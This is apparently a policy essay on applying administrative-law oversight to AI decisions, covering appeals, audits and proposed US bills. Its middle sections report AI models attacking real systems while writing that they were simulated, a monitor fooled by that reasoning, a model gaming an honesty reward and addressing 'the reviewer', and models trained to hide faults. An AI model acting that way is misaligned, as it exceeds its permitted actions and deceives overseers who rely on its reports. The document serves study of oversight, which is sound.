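Suppose an agency's AI model wrongly refuses 10,000 people, and all of them appeal. If a second examiner wrongly refuses 5% of them for unrelated reasons, 500 lose again. If a copy of the original model hears the appeals and repeats its reasoning, nearly all 10,000 lose again. A different model might share some of the first one's flaws. If shared flaws caused half of the refusals, those 5,000 people lose again, along with 5% of the other 5,000, for a total of 5,250.

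Human examiners don't err independently either, because they share manuals and supervisors. There is little direct evidence on how often copies of a model err together in government work. In the Opus 4.7 incident, four separate runs attacked the same wrong company, but all four had the same misleading instructions, which may explain much of the agreement.

Copies of a model can also disagree when the same evidence is presented to them differently. During its incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its steps. When researchers showed the same material to fresh copies, one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. A separate AI monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning accepted its claim that everything was simulated, and would have missed the incident. So an agency that uses AI to review refusals should probably show the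 reviewing model the claimant's evidence without the first model's reasons, although this would not remove a flaw that both copies had learned in training.

A fault is easier to find when a model repeats it across many decisions. If a fault affects 5% of a model's decisions, auditors who check 100 at random have a 99.4% chance of picking at least one affected case. If instead only one human examiner in a thousand makes the same mistake in 5% of her cases, the chance is about 0.5%. In both situations, the auditors still have to recognise the fault in the cases they check.

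### Experiments that nobody can run on an official

Investigators can also return a model to an earlier moment and change what it knows. Anthropic's researchers did this at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its most harmful plan. Given clearer signs that the systems were real, the model said they might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it continued to act outside the exercise in about 45% of runs either way. Its stated doubts apparently had little effect on what it did, although it mostly stopped when told outright that the systems were real. In the census case, the judges had to infer Wilbur Ross's motives from documents and testimony, because nobody could rerun his decision with different information.

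The experiments also led Anthropic to correct its account. In July 2026, the company had reported that the models apparently attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated, which is what the models had generally written. It later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote.

A company can replace a faulty model everywhere at once, but it may not know how to fix the fault. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning behind the original behaviour. By contrast, when Colorado's benefits software contained incorrect rules, programmers could find and rewrite them.

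### From procedure back to substance

Caputo hopes that overseers will eventually be able to examine decisions themselves and rely less on procedure. He thinks three kinds of research might make this possible for AI:

- Alignment research tries to make systems pursue the aims that people intend. Agencies use pay, promotion and supervision to keep officials loyal to a statute's purpose, but training might in some sense make that purpose the system's own. Overseers would then need fewer rules meant to catch divided loyalties.
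- Interpretability research examines what happens inside a model as it works. It might reveal whether a model really considered an alternative that a commenter had proposed, or whether its stated reason was a pretext.
- AI auditors could check every decision and pass the unusual ones to people. This would replace the fire alarm with a patrol, and would help claimants who never appeal.

He describes all this as speculative. So far, the evidence is mixed for each.

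Training can teach a model to impress its overseers, which is close to Caputo's complaint about agencies. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview in February. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Agencies do something similar when they pad their explanations for the judge who may read them. Anthropic could go back to an earlier version of the model, which is impossible with an agency, but only because it had noticed the problem.

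Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misconduct as severe as that in the 2026 incidents. AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested. In an account of earlier tests, AISI calls this kind of evaluation "still nascent" and says that finding out what a model will do is much harder than finding out what it can do. Agencies could reduce the problem by auditing a random sample of real decisions afterwards, since the model could not know which ones the auditors would pick.

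The clearest figures on AI auditors come from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 models to have a hidden fault, such as excessive flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An AI auditor questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its fault. The researchers counted an audit as successful if any guess was right.

| What the auditor could use | Successful audits |
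|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and transcripts from an existing auditing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation and an interpretability tool meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation and a helper model that wrote varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Some tools for looking inside the models raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that had learned their faults from written descriptions, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples. That is discouraging for agencies, because a benefits model trained on past decisions also learns from examples. The auditor was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. A stronger one would probably do better, but agencies would also be auditing stronger models.

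Anthropic's interpretability tools provided only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. The company still trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than these tools, although it knows that both can mislead. A judge trying to learn whether an agency's model had a hidden reason for denying a claim could not learn much from such tools today.

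Systems that watch for particular actions have done better. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents and could block it before it did harm. An agency could similarly prevent a model from stopping a payment unless there is a matching record. This control doesn't require anyone to know why the model tried to stop the payment.

### Is oversight getting cheaper?

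Caputo's proposal for audits depends on the cost of oversight growing more slowly than the complexity of what the government oversees. For example, if the cost rises with the square root of complexity, a system ten times as complex costs about three times as much to oversee.

Caputo says the claim that AI can meet this condition is falsifiable, but there is no agreed unit of complexity for testing it. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report a related difficulty in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluding that the capabilities they study are also getting harder to measure.

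Complexity and volume are separate problems, and AI already makes it much easier to check a large number of records. After the incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, just under 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. No human office could have read so much. But the company knew what it was looking for, and an earlier, smaller search had missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident.

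More complicated checks still need a lot of human work. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training exercises for its models faster than it could vet them. A person had to rule on each exercise that the software flagged, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings. In April the company froze changes to the exercises for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. People also have to decide what to test. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

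Caputo's condition probably holds for some simple, high-volume checks, such as whether each benefit refusal cites a document that is in the file. There is much less reason to think it holds for judging whether a model's forecast of deaths from soot is sound.

Even a good audit may leave the public with little to examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. But readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust, which the court in the cement case refused to ask of the public. If a government decision depended on such an audit, Caputo's proposal to let challengers' experts see secret material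 in confidence would matter more than the published summary.

Caputo expects some procedures to remain necessary even if audits become cheap and reliable, because comments and hearings also let people take part in decisions that bind them. An audit might show that a benefits model refuses 2% of valid claims. The agency would still have to decide whether 2% was acceptable, and people whose claims it might refuse would have good reason to want a say.

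## The tests applied to decisions about AI safety

AI companies and governments have to decide which AI models to test, how thoroughly, and which ones to keep off the market. AI systems could do much of this work, and may soon do better than the people responsible on some technical points. In his workshop paper, Caputo applied the lessons of administrative law to three such decisions, which companies now mostly make for themselves. Several proposals in Congress address a fourth, whether a model is too dangerous to release.

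The law on agencies suggests seven questions to ask about each of them:

1. How specific is the instruction? It should state a general policy and set boundaries that somebody can check.
2. Is the question technical, or does it contain a value choice?
3. Who holds the power to decide, and do they supervise any outsider who helps?
4. Who really decides? An official who approves every output unread has left the decision to the system.
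5. Did the public see the method and have a chance to criticise it before it took effect?
6. Can a court review the decision and the reasons for it?
7. Can the person bound by the decision contest it before someone with the power to change it?

A good answer to one question rarely makes up for a bad answer to another. Even if DOGE's staff had given ChatGPT a precise definition of DEI, they would still have had no power to cancel a grant. The last three questions matter most when a decision binds people who never agreed to it, so their importance depends largely on whether a company or a government is deciding.

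### Private and public decisions

The constitutional limits on delegation and the guarantee of due process apply to the government and, with narrow exceptions, not to companies. A company that decides how to test its own model binds only itself. A customer who dislikes how the company allocates computing power can complain under the contract they agreed to or go elsewhere. For private decisions like these, the seven questions are only advice about good design, but several would become legal requirements if a government agency made the same decisions.

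A private decision can still endanger people who have no contract with the company. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory, independent audits.

Legislation can also give a private decision legal force. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large AI developers to publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework would have to cover the thresholds a developer uses to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe. If a company adopted thresholds that an AI system had proposed, it would be legally bound by them. Unlike in the coal producers' case, the company would not be binding its rivals.

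But the company could also loosen its thresholds and publish its justification up to 30 days afterwards. And a duty to follow its own framework does little to constrain a company if the framework is vague. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies with a similar California law by describing its precautions only in cursory, general terms.

### When to run a full evaluation

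A company can't run every safety test on every version of a model, so it needs a threshold for running a full evaluation. Suppose it gives each version a short test of dangerous biological knowledge and uses the score to estimate the chance that the version is dangerous. A full evaluation costs $1 million and would catch the danger. If releasing a dangerous version would cause $500 million of harm, the evaluation is worth running whenever the chance exceeds 0.2%. If the company counts only its own $50 million loss from lawsuits and lost sales, it will run the evaluation only when the chance exceeds 2%.

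An AI system told to minimise the company's costs would choose the second threshold, and its calculation would be correct. The other $450 million of harm would fall on people outside the company who had no part in writing the instruction. So the system can estimate how dangerous a version with a given score is likely to be, but somebody has to tell it whose losses to count.

Caputo would let an AI system propose the threshold and a person accept or reject it. That person should see how the threshold changes under different assumptions about harm. If she sees only a recommended score of 60 out of 100, she has little basis for preferring 40.

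### Dividing the testing budget

Caputo's second example is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. There are never enough skilled testers, and an AI system might be better than managers at working out where testers would be most useful. Caputo adds that it might overcome people's biases about where risks come from.

Suppose testers find an average of two weaknesses in an hour spent on scams and 0.05 in an hour spent on biological weapons. A system that only counts weaknesses will put every hour into scams. If the company says that a biological weakness is 100 times as serious, an hour on biology is worth 5 and an hour on scams is worth 2, so the system will start with biology and move testers elsewhere as new weaknesses become harder to find. The factor of 100 is a value judgment, but managers can make it once, write it down and let the system assign the testers.

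This is the easiest of the four decisions to delegate. The company can reverse a bad allocation the following week, and nobody outside it is legally bound. The company also has a good reason not to publish the details, since attackers would learn from them where it isn't looking.

Caputo would require the system to explain its allocations and a person to approve "huge shifts". As with updates to a benefits model, the company should measure each shift from the last allocation a person approved. It should also reserve perhaps a tenth of the hours for risks chosen at random or by the testers. The system learns mainly from the weaknesses testers find, so it may never detect that it has neglected an area.

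### Allocating computing power

Companies already ration computing power among their customers. They charge more for heavier use, and consumer products such as ChatGPT have used "routers", programs that decide how much computing a request gets. An AI system can reasonably make these decisions by itself, because there are far too many for people to make and a bad one usually means only a slow or mediocre answer.

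Cutting a customer off is more serious. If a fraud detector wrongly closes the account of a clinic that uses a model to read scans, the clinic needs to know why and to reach a person who can reopen the account. In the United States, it would mostly have to rely on its contract for both. Caputo suggests that access to computing power might someday become so essential that users should have enforceable rights to it, much as agencies must follow fair procedures when they distribute essential benefits. Such rights seem premature while customers can switch between several suppliers, but the argument for them would be serious if one or two companies controlled most of the supply.

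The position is different when a government does the allocating. The Great American AI Act, a draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of, included a national research resource for AI. If an agency used an AI system to allocate computing time on a similar resource, the system could predict how long each project would run and fit more of them in. Those predictions would not determine whether cancer research should come before weather forecasting, so Congress or a responsible official would have to set the priorities.

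The agency would also face limits that a company doesn't. It generally could not refuse a project because it disliked the researcher's views, as the ruling on the humanities grants illustrates. A researcher who lost time that had already been promised under clear statutory criteria would have a better claim to a hearing than someone whose first application failed. Even if the exemption for grants and benefits excused the agency from notice and comment, the agency could still publish its method.

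### Keeping a dangerous model off the market

On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used its export control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5. According to Bullock, this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. He leaves open whether the order was wise, but objects that the government relied on legally doubtful powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. The order did not depend on an AI system, yet judged by the seven questions it did badly on who held the power, whether the public saw the method and whether the company could contest the decision.

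Four proposals would replace it with something more orderly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the fourth, a draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers before Politico published it.

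- Under the FRONTIER Act, independent private organisations would evaluate models and the government could block dangerous ones. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Under the MONITOR Act, private organisations would also do the evaluating, but a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- Under the SAFE AI Act draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release.
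- Under Anthropic's draft, private evaluators would certify themselves. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would make the decision.

None of these proposals is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the original FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of her revised version on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day, and a discussion draft followed. Targeted News Service also reported that Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Anthropic has said it would revise the part of its draft that overrides state laws, which it said was "not precise enough".

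All four leave the final decision to officials or judges, but an AI system could still supply the finding that settles it. Evaluators are likely to use AI to run tests and grade the results, since no human team could read everything a model produces. An official who receives a report that a model is "unacceptably dangerous" may have no practical way to disagree.

The instruction in the July version of FRONTIER is more specific than most statutes. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. Precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, given the probability and size of both. This can be written as *B* > *pD*, where *B* is the expected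 benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *D* the damage it would do.

A court would very probably accept this as an intelligible principle, but applying it is much harder. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $30 billion, the catastrophe would kill 5 million people, and the government values each life at $13 million. The damage would be $65 trillion, so the model passes only if the probability of catastrophe is below about 1 in 2,200. To establish that with 95% confidence by testing alone, evaluators would need about 6,500 trial deployments without a catastrophe, each as long and varied as real use. Nobody can do this, so the probability estimate will depend heavily on the judgment of a person or a model.

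The formula also contains a value choice, because it treats a small chance of 5 million deaths as acceptable if the benefits are large enough. Those benefits may go mostly to the company and its customers, while the risk falls on everyone. Congress is entitled to make that choice, but an evaluator's AI system shouldn't override it by quietly adding a margin of safety to its estimate or leaving one out.

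The SAFE AI Act draft raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The major questions doctrine would probably be no obstacle, since the draft grants this power explicitly. But an AI forecast of next year's capabilities can't determine what rate of growth is too fast. The timing is also a problem, because the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. For a while, the government could stop a model before writing most of the standards for judging one.

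### Supervising the evaluators, and the courts' part

Using private evaluators raises the same question of supervision as the horseracing authority did, and the July version of FRONTIER handles it fairly well. The Commerce Department would license only evaluators that were independent of the AI industry, approve their methods in advance, and revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had passed turned out to have inadequate safeguards. An evaluator could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice.

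Anthropic's draft has no standards for evaluators, and Hashim cites Bullock's warning that evaluators will compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The draft still has less of a constitutional problem with private power, because the evaluators' findings would decide nothing and the department would have to make its own case in court. But the department might learn very little from the audits when preparing that case.

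On publicity, the July version would require notice and comment for the regulations, but PolicyRisk's *HR9925* reports that it would exempt evaluators' reports and supporting materials from freedom-of-information requests. The public could comment on the general requirements but might never see the test a particular model failed. Some secrecy is sensible, since a published test of bioweapons knowledge could help both attackers and companies that want to train their models to pass it. But if a score on one automated test decided every case, the test would work as a rule, as the EPA's groundwater model did. The government should at least publish what the test measures and how often it has been wrong, and let outside experts examine the rest in confidence.

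The proposals differ most on the role of the courts. An order blocking a model under FRONTIER, MONITOR or SAFE would be a final agency action, so the company could sue unless Congress provided otherwise. The judges would probably defer to the agency's technical judgment if it was well explained. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, promises "due process" and says the emergency power would cover models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Under Anthropic's draft, the court would rule before the model was blocked and decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

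After the Fable 5 order, Anthropic understandably wants court hearings, which would protect a company from an administration with a grudge. But judges would have to settle scientific disputes they are poorly equipped to settle, perhaps while a dangerous model was still in use. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, points out that under the draft, the court must consider the harm of blocking a model to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of failing to block it. This defect is serious but easy to fix. It would be better to let an emergency order take effect immediately and require the government to defend it in court within a couple of weeks.

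Even a good procedure for companies does little for the people a model endangers. A company can sue if the government wrongly blocks its model, because it has lost money. But someone who fears a catastrophe from a wrongly approved model will struggle to show the concrete injury that federal courts require. An agency that worried mainly about losing lawsuits would therefore tend to approve models.

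### The results

The table gives the answers for all four decisions. The column on release findings assumes that Congress has passed something like FRONTIER, MONITOR or SAFE, and that an AI system produces the finding.

| Question | Evaluation threshold | Testing budget | Computing power | Finding that a model is too dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How specific is the instruction? | Too vague until someone says whose losses count | Specific enough once managers weight the risks | Specific enough for routine requests | Adequate in law, but hard to apply |
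| Is the question technical? | Partly | Mostly, after the weighting | Predicting demand is; setting priorities isn't | Partly; the acceptable risk is a value choice |
| Who holds the power? | The company, over its own models | The company | The company by contract, or an agency under a statute | The Commerce Department |
| Who really decides? | The person who accepts the proposal, if she sees the assumptions | The system, within limits | The system, except for cut-offs | Possibly the system, if officials can't check it |
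| Did the public see the method? | Only if the company or the law discloses it | No, for good reason | Users should see the main rules | The standard, but perhaps not the tests |
| Can a court review it? | Rarely, unless a statute applies | Rarely | Yes, under a contract or administrative law | Yes |
| Can the person bound contest it? | The company binds only itself, though outsiders bear risk | The company binds only itself | Yes, if the contract or statute allows it | The developer can, but people at risk mostly can't |
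| Best role for AI | Propose | Decide within limits | Decide routine requests | Supply evidence |

### The two closest calls

The evaluation threshold could reasonably be set by people or by an AI system. Setting it is mostly prediction, and an AI system could easily propose a better threshold than a committee would choose. If the company's board fixed in advance how much harm to count and whose, it could let the system set the threshold and adjust it for each new version without approving each change. The company would then need to check the system by fully evaluating some of the versions below the threshold.

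That check is weaker here than it would be for benefit claims, because there are so few models. Suppose 30 versions fall below the threshold in a year and three of them are dangerous. If the company fully evaluates five at random, it has a 43% chance of picking at least one dangerous version. Evaluating 15 raises the chance to 89%, but that is half of the versions the threshold was supposed to let the company skip. Until it can evaluate that many, a person should probably keep approving the threshold. If the government made one threshold binding on every company, setting it would become a public decision and should go through notice and comment, regardless of the system's record.

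The answer for the release finding depends on how long the finding lasts. Suppose 2% of new models are dangerous, and an automated evaluator catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it will flag 18 dangerous ones and 98 safe ones. If each flag meant a permanent ban, about five in six bans would be mistakes. If each flag meant a week's delay before release, many people would accept delaying 98 safe models to catch the 18 dangerous ones.

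So Congress could reasonably let an automated finding hold up a release for a week, during which an official would have to examine the evidence and either issue an order with reasons or allow the release. The hold should expire if she does nothing, because otherwise the system's finding would become a ban that nobody had decided on. An official who sees mostly false alarms might get used to lifting holds, and an understaffed office might let dangerous models through by missing the deadline. Congress could let a court extend the hold when the office needs more time.

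This works only for models that are not yet in use. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and businesses already depend on can do harm within hours, as can leaving a dangerous one running. For models in use, an official should normally decide first, with automatic shutdown reserved for signs of an attack in progress.
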